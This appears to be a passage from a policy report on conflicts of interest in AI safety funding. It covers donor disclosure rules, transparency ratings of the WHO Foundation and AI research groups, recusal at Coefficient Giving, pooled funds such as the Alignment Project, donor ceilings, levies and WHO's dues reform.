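The safety grader in the Alder example could write "We thank the Alder Foundation for its support", which would be true and almost useless. With a few more invented details, a useful disclosure might read like this:

- Donor: the Alder Foundation
- Amount: $3 million a year, which is 60% of the grader's budget
- Date: every year since 2023, with the next renewal due in March
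- Purpose: grading AI companies on safety
- Conditions: Alder sees the grades when the public does and can't change them
- Relevant holdings: $1.6 billion of shares in Northgate, 80% of Alder's assets
- Personal ties: one of the grader's directors used to work at Northgate

Without the last two items, Alder would look like a disinterested charity. Existing rules mostly don't require disclosure of the donor's holdings, because the people who designed the rules were thinking of companies that pay experts directly.

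| Rule | Who reports | What they report | What a similar rule for AI would miss about Alder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical journals' standard form | Authors | Support for the paper, and other financial ties from the past three years | Its shares in Northgate |
| Open Payments, a US government register | Drug and device companies | Payments to doctors and teaching hospitals | The whole grant, because a shareholder paid it and not the company |
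| "Truth in Testimony" rule, US House of Representatives | Witnesses from outside government | Related federal grants and contracts, and payments from foreign governments | The whole grant, because Alder is a private American donor |
| "Who Funds You?" ratings | Think tanks, voluntarily | Donors and amounts | Its shares in Northgate |

One big advantage of Open Payments over the others is that the payer does the reporting. A doctor who leaves a consulting fee off a journal's form can't remove it from the company's report, so anyone can compare the two. Private foundations' tax returns allow a similar check on AI groups, except when the money passes through a donor-advised fund.

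### Rating the WHO Foundation

"Who Funds You?" grades think tanks from A to E on how openly they report their funding. The website Open Democracy runs it. Maani and colleagues adapted the scale to the WHO Foundation, which raises money for the World Health Organization from companies and wealthy individuals whose gifts WHO can't easily accept itself. The original scale covers gifts of £5,000 or more. Maani and colleagues raised the threshold to $100,000, partly because the foundation sorts its anonymous gifts only into those above and below that amount. In their version:

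- An A requires the name of every funder above the threshold and the exact amount each gave.
- A B requires names for at least 85% of that money, and narrow bands for the amounts.
- A C requires names for at least 50%, and broad bands are enough.
- A D goes to groups that name only a minority of funders, or name them unsystematically.
- An E means they report next to nothing.

The foundation received $82.8 million between May 2020 and the end of 2023, and 62.3% of it came from anonymous donors.

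| Period | Total received | From named donors | Anonymous gifts over $100,000 | All anonymous gifts | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2020–December 2021 | $28.2 million | $18.6 million | 9.6% | 33.9% | B |
| 2022 | $38.4 million | $10.5 million | 62.9% | 72.7% | D |
| 2023 | $16.1 million | $2.1 million | 79.8% | 87.1% | D |

The two D ratings would stand even if every named gift in 2022 was a large one, because the foundation would still have named the donors of only 30% of its large-gift money that year. In 2023, it named the donors of only 14%.

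The B is less certain because the percentages in the table are shares of all donations, while the scale considers only large gifts. If all $18.6 million from named donors came in large gifts, the foundation named the source of 87% of its large-gift money, just enough for a B. If more than about $3.3 million of it came in smaller gifts, the share falls below 85% and the rating drops to a C. Maani and colleagues also once give the anonymous share for this period as 16.8%, which would rule out a B, but their data support 9.6%. The foundation's openness clearly got worse, though perhaps by one grade rather than two.

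In 2023, one anonymous donor gave the foundation more than $11 million for its own running costs, over two thirds of its income that year. The foundation's chief executive has said that donors ask for anonymity because other fundraisers would pursue them or people might target them for their wealth. That is a decent reason to protect someone who gives a few thousand dollars, but a poor one when a single gift keeps the organisation running. WHO itself publishes the name of every contributor and the purpose of each gift.

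Disclosing donors' names lets outsiders raise concerns that they couldn't raise about anonymous gifts. Campaigners objected after the foundation accepted a large early gift from the food company Nestlé, and the BMJ reported in 2022 that the foundation would take no more money from the company. The foundation also disclosed that Meta had paid for work in WHO's communications and digital health departments while critics were blaming social media companies for spreading health misinformation.

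Even disclosure that earned an A would leave a lot out. The foundation's lists give the year of each gift and the title of the programme it was for, but not the agreements with donors, so Maani and colleagues couldn't tell whether the foundation or the donor had proposed the work.

### Rating AI groups on the same scale

Epoch AI lists every gift of $70,000 or more. If the list names every donor, it meets both requirements for an A under the $100,000 threshold. Under the original £5,000 threshold it would not earn an A, because it leaves out gifts below $70,000. It would probably still earn a B. Epoch AI received $22.7 million from Coefficient Giving in a single grant, so those smaller gifts are unlikely to make up 15% of its income.

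METR does much worse. It can't get an A because it leaves some donors unnamed, or a B because it doesn't give amounts or bands. A group that omits bands can still earn a C if it names all its funders, but METR doesn't, so it gets a D, the same rating as the WHO Foundation in 2023. METR could reach an A by publishing a list like Epoch's.

These ratings measure openness and tell us little about independence, since Epoch probably depends on Dustin Moskovitz's fortune far more than METR does.

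Donor-advised funds can also let an organisation score well on the scale without naming its original donors. The Horizon Institute got 47% of its grant money from organisations that mainly run such funds. If Horizon listed those organisations as its donors, with exact amounts, it would meet the wording of the criteria for an A. If a rater treated that 47% as anonymous, Horizon would have named the source of only 53% and could get no more than a C.

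The grades on the scale don't take into account what the donors own, which can be very hard to find out in AI. *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Jacobine, 2026) reproduces part of a New York Times article about the Anthropic shares that Moskovitz and Cari Tuna moved to a nonprofit in 2025 to avoid profiting personally from selling them. Their spokesman, Mike Levine, declined to name the nonprofit. The transfer addresses the couple's personal gain, but a grantee of that nonprofit would still depend on Anthropic's share price, perhaps without knowing it.

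### Affiliations missing from a policy paper

Disclosure often fails because people leave things out. In 2024 seventeen researchers published *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, which argued that governments should demand strong evidence of a risk before adopting policies that would be hard to reverse. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) reports that five of the seventeen had company ties that the article didn't mention. One was Meta's vice president of AI research. The others had co-founded World Labs, Together.ai, Databricks, Anyscale and :probabl, all of which AI regulation might affect.

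In October 2024 the authors added a note saying that several of them had unlisted affiliations and that the article expressed only their personal views. They didn't say which authors or which companies. Readers of the note know that conflicts exist but can't judge them, which is arguably more frustrating than the original lack of disclosure.

Casper and colleagues call the ties "conveniently hidden", which is a little strong, because they identified all of them. But a legislator's aide with an hour to read the article might not have looked for them. There is no evidence that the ties changed the article's recommendations. Twelve of its authors had no such ties, and it called for incident reporting and outside testing, which companies don't always welcome.

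Casper and colleagues argue that governments should act early to make companies produce evidence about risks, so they had a motive to discredit the article's argument for waiting. Still, anyone can check whether an affiliation appears on a paper. The same standard should apply to people on their side of the debate. Someone who argues for strict rules while living on a grant from an Anthropic shareholder should disclose both the grant and the funder's shares.

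### When disclosure makes advice worse

Full disclosure can also backfire. Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore tested this in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005) by asking people to estimate the value of the coins in a jar after a brief look from a distance. Each estimator received a suggestion from an adviser who could examine the jar more closely. Some advisers earned more when the estimate was accurate, and others earned more when it was too high. Some estimators with advisers from the second group learned how their adviser was paid.

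Conflicted advisers exaggerated, and they exaggerated more when the estimator knew about the conflict. Estimators who had been warned discounted the advice, but too little to cancel the extra exaggeration, so on average they did worse than those who hadn't been warned. As an invented example, suppose a jar holds $18. An adviser with a secret conflict suggests $20, and the estimator believes it. An adviser whose conflict is known suggests $24, and the estimator takes off $2 and guesses $22.

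The advisers may have felt entitled to exaggerate to listeners who had been warned, or they may have raised their numbers to offset the discount they expected. Either could happen outside a laboratory. But the participants were strangers playing for small sums, and an adviser who exaggerated lost nothing. A think tank that overstates a danger risks its reputation, and its opponents will read the report closely.

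Later experiments by some of the same researchers suggest that disclosure can both harm and help. Sunita Sah, Loewenstein and Cain found in *The Burden of Disclosure* (2013) that people trusted advice less after the adviser disclosed a conflict of interest but felt more pressure to follow it, because refusing would imply that the adviser was dishonest. The pressure eased when the disclosure came from a third party or the person could decide in private. It is less of a worry for a published report than for a meeting between a lawmaker and a friendly expert. In *Nothing to Declare* (2014), Sah and Loewenstein let advisers turn down the conflict, and advisers were more likely to turn it down if they would otherwise have had to disclose it. The main benefit of making AI groups name their donors might therefore be that some groups refuse gifts.

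The estimators in the coin experiment could at least tell which way the adviser wanted to push them, but readers of work funded by AI donors often can't tell which way a donor might want to push them. Moskovitz, for instance, has said that AI is moving too fast and that Anthropic and its rivals should slow down, although a nonprofit he chose would presumably lose money if they did.

### Holden Karnofsky as a test of recusal

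Coefficient co-founder Holden Karnofsky, who is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, helped run the organisation until July 2023, according to *Holden Karnofsky is Leaving Open Phil for the Carnegie Endowment* (Berger, 2024). He left Coefficient's staff in April 2024 to write about AI risk as a visiting scholar at Carnegie, a foreign policy think tank.

In *Joining the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace*, Karnofsky (2024) explains that he no longer did much grantmaking, but that people were still unsure about his part in funding decisions, which was a particular problem because of his marriage. He stayed on Open Philanthropy's board "at least for the time being". He was on neither of its two boards in its 2025 *Governance* list or in Coefficient Giving's *Our Structure* as of April 2026, so he seems to have no formal role there today. The lists don't show when he left,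 so it isn't clear whether he was still a board member when he joined Anthropic in January 2025. Anthropic didn't announce the hire. The company confirmed it to Fortune after he updated his LinkedIn profile, and Fortune reported that he was working on Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing the risks of its models.

Daniela Amodei's household has a multibillion-dollar financial interest in Anthropic. Each of the company's seven co-founders owns about 240 million shares, worth $14 billion before its stock market listing, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already*. The founders have pledged to give away four-fifths of their wealth. If Amodei keeps only the remaining fifth, worth $2.8 billion, a 1% fall in Anthropic's share price would cost her household $28 million and reduce what she can give away by $112 million.

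Karnofsky has been unusually open about his conflicts of interest. His biography at the Carnegie Endowment mentioned his marriage and his exposure to Anthropic and OpenAI through his wife. When a reader suggested that he might be among the people with most to lose from a pause in AI development, he answered that he had a significant conflict of interest "that isn't going away". He gave reasons why his wife did not plan to sell all her shares: it was her decision, the shares carried important voting rights, and he couldn't claim to be impartial about his wife's company even if she owned none of it.

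The last point is convincing, and it shows why selling shares would not fully resolve a conflict that also involves a marriage. Karnofsky added that he would pause AI development if it were up to him, and that nearly everything he advocated would tend to lower the value of the shares. He said readers would have to decide for themselves how to weigh the conflict. That is an honest answer, but it leaves readers with the task that the estimators in the coin experiment did badly.

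Recusal would have been a weak protection while he still oversaw grants. He could have withdrawn from a single decision, such as a grant to a group that tests Anthropic's models. But a think tank that favours licensing, a fellowship that sends AI experts to Congress and a campaign for a pause all affect Anthropic too. He would have had to withdraw from nearly all of the AI programme, which is close to leaving, and he eventually left. Luke Muehlhauser had a similar conflict but gave up his role at Anthropic instead, resigning from its board because the position conflicted with his work at Open Philanthropy.

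Leaving an organisation also doesn't undo a person's past influence on it. Berger credits Karnofsky with doing more than anyone else to establish the organisation's culture and views, and with recruiting and training a generation of its leaders. Some of those people presumably still decide on AI grants. This is a reason to expect Coefficient's views on AI to resemble his, but it is weak evidence of a financial motive, because he formed much of his outlook before Anthropic existed.

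### What Coefficient's rules cover

Coefficient Giving now requires everyone who investigates grants to keep a list of relationships and financial interests that might cause a conflict. The list covers family, romantic partners, close friends, former employers, mentors and anyone who supports them financially, wherever these overlap with their grants. Staff must update it at least once a year. The legal team then recommends a response to each conflict, and the options become progressively stricter:

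1. The investigator tells the other people who must approve the grant.
2. An independent reviewer also evaluates it.
3. The investigator withdraws from it altogether.

Coefficient also discourages staff from joining the boards of grantees and bans them from trading shares in companies on a restricted list. These rules are sensible and stricter than the law requires. However, one factor in how Coefficient responds to a conflict is whether a reasonable alternative reviewer is available. In a field as small as AI safety, the people who know a proposal best often know its author too, so the strictest response may be hardest to use where personal ties are most common.

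The rules also apply only to what the policy calls team members. Moskovitz and Tuna sit on both of Coefficient's boards, and Tuna chairs them. Moskovitz used to attend Anthropic's board meetings as a non-voting observer. In a comment under Karnofsky's announcement, a writer who is evidently Moskovitz (he refers to "Cari and I") thanks Daniela Amodei for bringing Karnofsky to the couple's first meeting with him. If both donors withdrew from every decision that affected Anthropic, the board that oversees grantmaking would be left with only Berger and Elie Hassenfeld, who runs GiveWell, and they would be spending money that the couple could stop providing at any time. Donors can't really recuse themselves from their own fortune without giving someone else control of it.

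This gap will matter more if Anthropic's founders and staff become Coefficient's clients. Smith describes Coefficient as a favourite of Anthropic executives and expects it and the OpenAI Foundation to be the two main vehicles for the new AI philanthropy.

### Why Open Philanthropy stopped publishing relationships

Outsiders can't see how often Coefficient uses any of these measures. It once published many of its staff's ties to grantees alongside its grant descriptions. According to Open Philanthropy's *Relationship Disclosure Policy*, it generally stopped doing this in August 2017, while Karnofsky led it, and removed most of the old disclosures from its website. It kept a few that people had already discussed in public or that readers needed in order to understand the case for a grant.

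Open Philanthropy gave two reasons for cutting back its public disclosures of relationships. Its view of which information was important to share had changed, and some disclosures seemed to intrude unnecessarily on the privacy of staff and grantees. It still required staff to report relationships internally before anyone approved a grant. The change was consistent with a wider reduction in publishing, since Open Philanthropy had stopped writing in detail about most grants by default in September 2016.

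Privacy is a strong reason not to disclose some ties. A junior employee shouldn't have to disclose a romantic relationship publicly because their partner works for a grantee. Privacy is a much weaker reason to withhold a senior executive's financial interests, and it doesn't justify publishing nothing about a conflict. Coefficient could, for instance, report without naming anyone that an investigator had a close family tie to a grantee and took no part in the decision. It could also publish yearly totals of conflicts reported, independent reviews and recusals.

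Internal disclosure lets the colleagues who approve grants ask questions, demand a second opinion or say no, which a stranger reading a website can't do. But these colleagues may share the same friends and former employers, which makes it harder for them to notice a bias they have in common.

Other organisations disclose more. *Make CoI Policies Public* (2023) points out that the Hewlett, Carnegie and Gates foundations publish their conflict of interest policies, and praises GiveWell for keeping a public page of relationships. GiveWell also discloses in one place that Tuna sits on its board, that Hassenfeld sits on Coefficient's, and that it limits its dependence on Coefficient and Good Ventures by capping their support at 20% of its operating expenses.

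### Rules that exclude donors

Some institutions refuse the money instead. Article 5.3 of the World Health Organization's tobacco treaty obliges governments to protect their tobacco policies from the industry's commercial interests. The article's guidelines advise governments to limit contact with the industry and accept no contributions from it. In 2016, WHO's members adopted a framework for dealing with non-state actors that bars WHO from engaging with the tobacco and arms industries and calls for particular caution with other industries that harm health.

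The WHO Foundation's gift policy excludes makers of tobacco and firearms, but Maani and colleagues point out that it doesn't mention fossil fuels, alcohol, sugary drinks or vaping. Climate change is one of the foundation's priorities, yet most of the foundation's money comes from anonymous donors, so outsiders can't tell whether oil companies are among them. They also can't verify that the foundation follows its existing exclusions.

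A tobacco-style ban would only partly suit AI. Health ministries want people to stop smoking, so they lose little by avoiding cigarette companies. Most governments want their citizens to use AI, and they can't test an unreleased model without the company's cooperation. But they could work with AI companies without accepting their money. Under such a rule, the British government's AI Security Institute could have tested OpenAI's models but could not have accepted the company's $7.5 million for its research fund.

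Nonprofits have a harder time deciding whom to exclude. METR's ban on gifts from AI companies and their staff doesn't seem to cover outside investors, who can have just as much at stake. Banning everyone who owns AI shares would go too far, since almost any foundation with a broad stock portfolio owns some. A limit on the share of a donor's assets held in one company would be more practical. If a grader refused donors with more than 10% of their assets in any one company it examined, Alder, at 80%, would be excluded. The OpenAI Foundation, which owns little besides OpenAI, couldn't fund a grade of OpenAI. The Gates Foundation would have passed a similar test for Coca-Cola in 2010, with about 3% of its assets in the company.

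Good Ventures could pass or fail the rule. Suppose it is the nonprofit that received the couple's Anthropic shares, and its other assets are still worth $7.94 billion. If the shares it still holds are worth $500 million, they make up about 6% of its assets and it passes. If they are worth $7.7 billion, as one critic of METR claims, they make up 49% and it fails. A grantee could not apply the rule until the donors said which nonprofit holds the shares and how many are left.

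## Do pooled funds and other structural separations work better?

The safety grader in the Alder example could keep Alder's money and change who decides on it. Alder would pay into a pooled fund, in which several donors combine their money and a single body allocates it, and the grader would apply to the fund. Alder's hold on the grader would weaken a great deal if the fund met four conditions:

1. Several donors give comparable amounts.
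2. None of them earmarks its contribution.
3. The donors can't remove the people who allocate the money.
4. The fund publishes its decisions and the reasons for them.

A donor who gives most of a pooled fund's money can close it by leaving. If donors earmark their gifts, the fund does little more than pass the money on. Allocators whom a donor can dismiss have the same reason as grantees to guess what the donor wants. Publishing the fund's decisions helps outsiders notice these problems but doesn't prevent them.

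### How far does a pool dilute one donor?

In the table, the grader still gets $3 million of its $5 million budget whether the money comes from Alder or a pool. If a donor leaves, the pool cuts every grant in proportion. The effective number of donors is 1 divided by the sum of the donors' squared shares, a measure economists use for market concentration.

| Source of the $3 million | Effective number of donors | Grader's loss if the largest donor leaves | Share of the grader's budget |
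|---|---|---|---|
| Alder alone | 1 | $3 million | 60% |
| Pool: Alder 80%, four others 5% each | 1.5 | $2.4 million | 48% |
| Pool: Alder 50%, five others 10% each | 3.3 | $1.5 million | 30% |
| Pool: five equal donors | 5 | $0.6 million | 12% |

A five-donor pool in which Alder gives 80% of the money effectively has about one and a half donors. It could even be worse than a direct grant, because the grader would thank the pool on its website and readers might never learn that Alder contributed.

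Equal contributions also achieve little if the donors all own the same asset. Suppose the five equal donors each hold mostly Northgate stock, its price halves, and each donor halves its giving. The grader loses $1.5 million, as much as if a donor who supplied half the pool had left. For AI, then, the list needs a fifth condition, that the donors' fortunes depend on different things.

### Coefficient's funds and the AI Safety Fund

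Coefficient Giving handled over $200 million from outside donors in 2025, but the pooled funds that Cari Tuna named in the Stanford PACS interview deal with lead poisoning and economic growth. Coefficient Giving said in October 2025 that in AI safety it typically advised other donors on their own giving and did not create central pools.

Pooling suits laboratory research and testing better than advocacy, because a pool would hide who the funders are. A conservative policy group benefits from funders who are identifiably conservative, and a group working on European policy benefits from European ones. Coefficient sends donors who want a pool to Longview Philanthropy and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund. Its own structure fails the third condition because Moskovitz and Tuna sit on both of its boards.

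The AI Safety Fund comes closer to a true pool. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set it up in October 2023 with three foundations and Jaan Tallinn. The Meridian Institute, an outside nonprofit, ran it at first, and Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants* described the administration as independent. In June 2025 Meridian announced that it was closing, and the forum has managed the money directly since then, according to the forum's *AI Safety Fund*. The four companies founded the forum, so the fund lost its main structural protection, though no one had decided to remove it.

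In December 2025 the Frontier Model Forum announced 11 grants totalling more than $5 million, chosen from over 100 proposals. The announcement lists the project titles but not the individual amounts or the reviewers' names. Two of the recipients, Apollo Research and SecureBio, also evaluate the donors' models. Apollo has a rule against accepting grants from organisations it evaluates. The rule may be newer than this award, or Apollo may not count money from a pool. If it doesn't, AI companies that Apollo evaluates can get around a good rule by giving through a shared pool.

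### The Alignment Project

The British government's AI Security Institute leads the largest of these joint funds, the Alignment Project, which pays for research on making AI systems behave as people intend and on controlling those that don't. The fund opened in July 2025 with £15 million and now has more than £27 million. Its backers include government bodies in Britain, Canada and Australia, several philanthropic funders, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business.

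OpenAI's $7.5 million is roughly a fifth of the total, well short of the 80% in the second row of the table, although the AI companies' combined share could be much larger. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* says that the company's money does not create a new selection process or influence the existing one.

The selection rules separate some of the roles well. A research sponsor from the UK AI Security Institute helps each shortlisted applicant improve the proposal but can't sit on the panel that judges it. According to the institute's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025), this separation avoids "advocacy bias". A selection board then makes the funding decisions using five criteria the institute published in advance.

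Other terms make the project look less like a pool and more like a shared application system:

- Each funder may also score applications by its own criteria, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*.
- Some funders accept companies as applicants and others don't, and venture capital funders take shares in the companies they support.
- Limits on publication depend on who supplies the money for a project.
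- Grantees get their money monthly in arrears, after reporting on milestones, though the funders may occasionally pay one instalment early.

The last term leaves grantees dependent on the project, because a team that loses its sponsors' confidence could run short of money within weeks. The research agenda also suits its backers. It covers how to control and design AI systems, and applicants can't spend the money on lobbying. A study of whether companies should build such systems at all would not fit easily.

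Expert advisers bring further ties. The UK AI Security Institute lists advisers who guide the project's research focus, including Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, and Zico Kolter, whom Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* identified as a member of OpenAI's board. Neither necessarily votes on grants, but an adviser who shapes the priorities can affect every application, even without reviewing any.

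### Two American models

The US National Science Foundation has run a joint programme on safe machine learning with Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures. Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures draw on the same fortune, so the programme had only two independent sources of money. Its main protection against donor influence was that a public agency ran the competition with its own reviewers. Applicants had little reason to please Open Philanthropy's staff, although the donor had already influenced the choice of subject by offering money for safety research.

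The Health Effects Institute, which studies how air pollution affects health, is a better model because its funders want different things. Since 1980 the US Environmental Protection Agency and the vehicle industry have each supplied about half of its core funding. One committee chooses and oversees the research, and a second committee with no part in those choices reviews the results. The institute publishes results whether or not they suit its funders.

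Its best-known test came when industry groups questioned two large studies that linked fine particles in the air to earlier deaths. The institute obtained the original data and had a new team reanalyse them. In 2000 it reported that the main findings held up, which supported stricter limits on pollution. That result was unwelcome to the companies that paid half the institute's costs, but welcome to the agency that paid the other half. The case therefore shows that the institute could resist the companies, but not whether it could resist the agency.

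AI has no exact equivalent of this arrangement. The Alignment Project has governments and companies among its donors, but both want AI to succeed commercially, and its rules let individual funders add their own scoring. In a closer equivalent, a regulator and the developers would each pay half, and neither could choose the studies or see the results early.

| Fund | Comparable donors? | Free of earmarking? | Allocators protected from donors? | Published decisions? |
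|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving's AI work | No; one couple dominates | No; each donor chooses what to support | No | Grants, but not refusals |
| AI Safety Fund | Individual amounts not given | Within its set research topics | Not since 2025 | Grantees, but not individual amounts |
| Alignment Project | OpenAI gives about a fifth | Partly | Mostly | Criteria in advance |
| National Science Foundation programme | One agency and one fortune | Within one subject | Yes | Awards |
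| Health Effects Institute | Yes, in two halves | Largely | Yes | Research results |

### Money that is harder to withdraw

A donor can also reduce its influence by giving multi-year core funding, which the recipient may spend as it decides. In the earlier illustration of 100 policy groups, ten yearly renewals raised the congenial groups' share of the field from 50% to 76%. With five-year grants and the same renewal rates, there would be only two renewals in ten years, and the share would rise to 56%. The donor might be choosier about larger grants, which would reduce the benefit of longer terms.

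Recipients of long grants still worry about the final year. An endowment removes that worry because the recipient lives on investment returns and never has to ask for money again, but it is very expensive. At a payout of 4% a year, the grader would need $75 million to replace Alder's $3 million. Even the $36.6 million that Redwood received in 2025 would produce less than $1.5 million a year at that rate, about half of what Redwood spent in 2024. An endowment also lets a group that does poor work carry on indefinitely.

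*The financial sustainability of the World Health Organization* (Reddy, Mazhar and Lencucha, 2018) reviewed 56 articles with proposals for WHO's finances, including an endowment, a multi-year financing framework, and higher overhead charges on earmarked gifts so that these gifts cover a fuller share of common costs. WHO may already charge up to 35% overhead, but donors can respond by taking their projects to a cheaper organisation.

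### A ceiling on one donor's share

A ceiling limits the share of an institution's income that can come from one source. Suppose a think tank gets $4 million a year from one donor and $1 million from everyone else. Under a 50% ceiling, the main donor could give only $1 million, so without new donors the think tank's income would fall from $5 million to $2 million. Under a 20% ceiling, the donor could give only $250,000, and total income would fall to $1.25 million.

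A ceiling therefore does little harm to an organisation with many potential donors but could ruin one without them. It also gives other donors more influence, because each dollar they give lets the organisation accept more from the main donor. Coefficient Giving occasionally offers formal one-for-one matching grants to encourage its grantees to find more donors. Under this approach, grantees raise the new money first and so avoid the funding cut that a ceiling can cause.

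Capping each donor's share can cost an organisation a lot of money. The strictest proposal for WHO, in *Strengthening the WHO in the pandemic era* (M’ikanatha and Welliver, 2021), would let no member state supply more than 4% of WHO's money and no outside partner more than 3%, or 1% if the gift was earmarked. There was reason to worry about concentration, since nine donors then supplied over 60% of the total. But at its 2025 rate, the Gates Foundation would give about $517 million over two years. The 1% cap would be $62 million, based on WHO's $6.2 billion target for 2026–27, which includes polio and emergencies. If all the foundation's gifts were earmarked, WHO would have to turn down about $455 million.

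M'ikanatha and Welliver meant the ceilings to go with a budget of $16.8 billion, three times the level at the time, with dues supplying at least 70% of it. Even with that budget, a 1% ceiling would be $168 million, about a third of what the foundation gives. Without the larger budget, the ceiling would mostly make WHO smaller.

### Selling or separating AI shares

Under all the measures so far, the donor keeps its shares. If Alder sold its $1.6 billion of Northgate shares and bought a broad mix of investments, a harsh safety grade would no longer cost it $160 million. US private foundations pay a 1.39% tax on investment gains, so Alder would owe at most about $22 million. It could lose more by accepting a lower price for such a large block of shares and by missing any later rise in their value. Alder would also lose its shareholder votes, which matters if it hoped to push Northgate towards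 caution.

Ring-fencing is a cheaper compromise. Alder could sell $30 million of shares and give the cash to an independent trustee, who would pay the grader $3 million a year for ten years. Neither a fall in Northgate's share price nor a change of mind at Alder would then affect the grader's funding. Alder would still want a good grade for Northgate, but it could not punish a bad one until the trustee's money ran out. Because the transfer is irrevocable, it would protect the grader better than the Gates Foundation's approach of separating investment staff from grant staff.

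Neither measure changes what a donor believes, so a former Northgate investor who still thinks the company is the most responsible in the industry may keep funding people who agree.

### Levies on developers

A levy would make AI companies pay for scrutiny without letting them choose who carries it out. A 1% charge on $45 billion of combined revenue would raise $450 million a year, equal to the low estimate of all philanthropic spending on AI safety and security in 2024.

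A levy works only if the companies can't bargain over how the money is used. The US Food and Drug Administration gets close to half its budget from fees on the companies it regulates. Every five years, the agency negotiates the terms of the drug fees with the industry before Congress renews them, which gives companies a regular chance to press for faster reviews. A permanent levy paid to a body with its own board would avoid some of that pressure. The funding would still depend on the industry's success, but through its revenue rather than its share prices, which can fall much faster.

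### WHO's attempt to replace gifts with dues

WHO is a good test of whether reform can end an institution's dependence on donors, because its members agreed on the problem and set a target. In 2022 they compromised on a target of dues worth half of the core budget by 2030–31. Iwunna and colleagues report that an independent panel on pandemics had recommended two thirds, and that another expert committee thought up to 100% was possible.

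The target is also less ambitious than it sounds, because it is half of the 2022–23 base budget. Devex's *WHO pleads for 20% funding increase as some countries push back* puts this at $2.182 billion, which will buy less by 2030 because of inflation. Members approved a 20% rise in dues in 2023 and a second rise in May 2025. The table compares the dues for each two-year budget with the present base budget of $4.2 billion.

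| Two-year budget | Dues | Share of $4.2 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 2020–21, before the reform | $957 million | 23% |
| 2024–25, after the first rise | $1,148 million | 27% |
| 2026–27, after the second rise | $1,378 million | 33% |
| 2026–27, if the United States pays nothing | $1,075 million | 26% |
| Target for 2030–31 | $2,182 million | 52% |

Anderson (2025), in *Nations Approve WHO Membership Fee Increase as US Exit Squeezes Budget*, reports that dues will make up 40% of the base budget in 2026–27, but the amounts work out to 33%. Part of the rise in dues' share comes from the budget cut. If WHO had kept its planned $5.3 billion budget, the same dues would cover 26% of it.

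The fourth row, which uses figures from Health Policy Watch's *China's 2026 WHO Fee Could Match US Levels Today*, is the most discouraging. Two 20% increases should have raised total WHO dues by 44%, but without the United States they have risen by only 12%.

Some members also fail to pay on time. Sassmannshausen (2026), in *WHO Member States Warn of Acute Operational Risks Amidst Severe Budget Cuts*, reports a collection rate of 70%, with more than $184 million unpaid for 2025. According to Think Global Health, the United States owed three quarters of that sum, and another 46 countries had not paid in full within the year. The other members therefore paid nearly 90% of what they owed. If they pay at the same rate in 2026 and 2027, WHO will collect about $960 million from them, almost exactly what it charged all members in 2020–21. Some late payments will presumably arrive later.

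Donors' habits have hardly changed. Voluntary contributions made up 84% of WHO's revenue in 2020–21 and 83% in 2025, when only the first rise in dues had taken effect. Of the voluntary money for WHO's programmes, about 11% was flexible or tied only to a broad theme in 2020–21 and 8% in 2025, though the two sources may classify gifts slightly differently.

### What blocked the rest?

One obstacle was that governments preferred to let others pay. Reddy and colleagues describe years of reluctance to raise dues, and quote Margaret Chan, then the director-general, as saying that higher funding was "hard to sell" to parliaments and the public. China resisted the second rise early in 2025, but nobody objected when the Assembly voted, perhaps because the American departure had made the danger obvious. China also promised $500 million over five years, although it was unclear whether this included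 its dues.

The two hardest increases are still to come. Members would have to approve a rise of about 26% in each of the next two budgets to get from $1,378 million to the target. If the United States never pays, the other members would need two rises of more than 40%. The Assembly will vote on the next increase in May 2027.

WHO also has almost no means of enforcement. Its strongest penalty is to suspend a country's vote, which is a weak threat to the United States because the US government says it has already left. Members agreed in May 2026 to suspend the US vote from May 2027 if the country still owes about $280 million, according to Health Policy Watch's *World Health Assembly to Suspend USA’s Voting Rights, Retains Iran’s*.

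The reform still ended a freeze on dues that had lasted about three decades, and without the two rises WHO would have far less flexible money after the American exit. But WHO had compulsory dues, a target and broad agreement, and four years of effort have only roughly offset the loss of one member. AI groups that hope to replace donors with public money have none of these advantages.

### Speed, expertise and political pressure

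In the Stanford PACS interview, Tuna agrees with Reich that philanthropy is freer than government to fund things that may fail, and stresses that donors can act early on a specialist's judgement. Coefficient's early AI safety grants are a fair example. They began in 2015, when few public bodies took the subject seriously, and a committee representing ten donors might well have rejected them.

But structure doesn't fully determine speed. Tuna says that Coefficient identified lead poisoning as a possible cause to fund in 2019 but was slow to act, partly because it waited for more data. The Alignment Project planned to decide on its first applications eight to ten weeks after the deadline, despite having two stages and many backers. The AI Safety Fund, which has fewer donors, announced its latest grantees about a year after it asked for proposals, though some may have received money sooner.

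The objection about expertise is harder to answer because few people can judge a technical AI safety proposal, and many of them work for the companies, the donors or the applicants. A pool that excluded them all would make worse decisions. The Health Effects Institute and the Alignment Project both divide the work so that people who help develop a project don't also judge it. This limits how much any one expert can favor a friend, but it can't correct a mistaken belief that all the experts share.

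Pooling can also concentrate influence further. If every donor joined the same fund, a group that the fund rejected would have no other funder to approach, and a single committee's tastes would shape the field even more than one couple's do now. Several medium-sized pools with different donors and reviewers would be safer than one large one, though they would duplicate some work.

Osborne (2025), in *Rethinking global health financing*, argues for compulsory, pooled public money on the grounds that donors' funds can disappear overnight, whereas taxes rest on a social contract and political accountability. The American withdrawal from WHO is a strong counterexample to the idea that public money is more reliable. Governments also put pressure on institutions over what they say. M’ikanatha and Welliver write that large contributors among WHO's member states have opposed evidence-based policies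 on sugar, tobacco and breast-milk substitutes for political reasons.

A government that funds AI evaluators could behave the same way. It may want to attract AI companies, protect a national champion or avoid alarming voters before an election. Public money is most useful where a law fixes it for several years and ministers can't appoint or dismiss the people who spend it. It also helps if evaluators have some private income, so that neither a minister nor a donor alone can close them down.

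### The safeguards compared

| Safeguard | What it blocks | What it leaves | Main cost | Evidence that it works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
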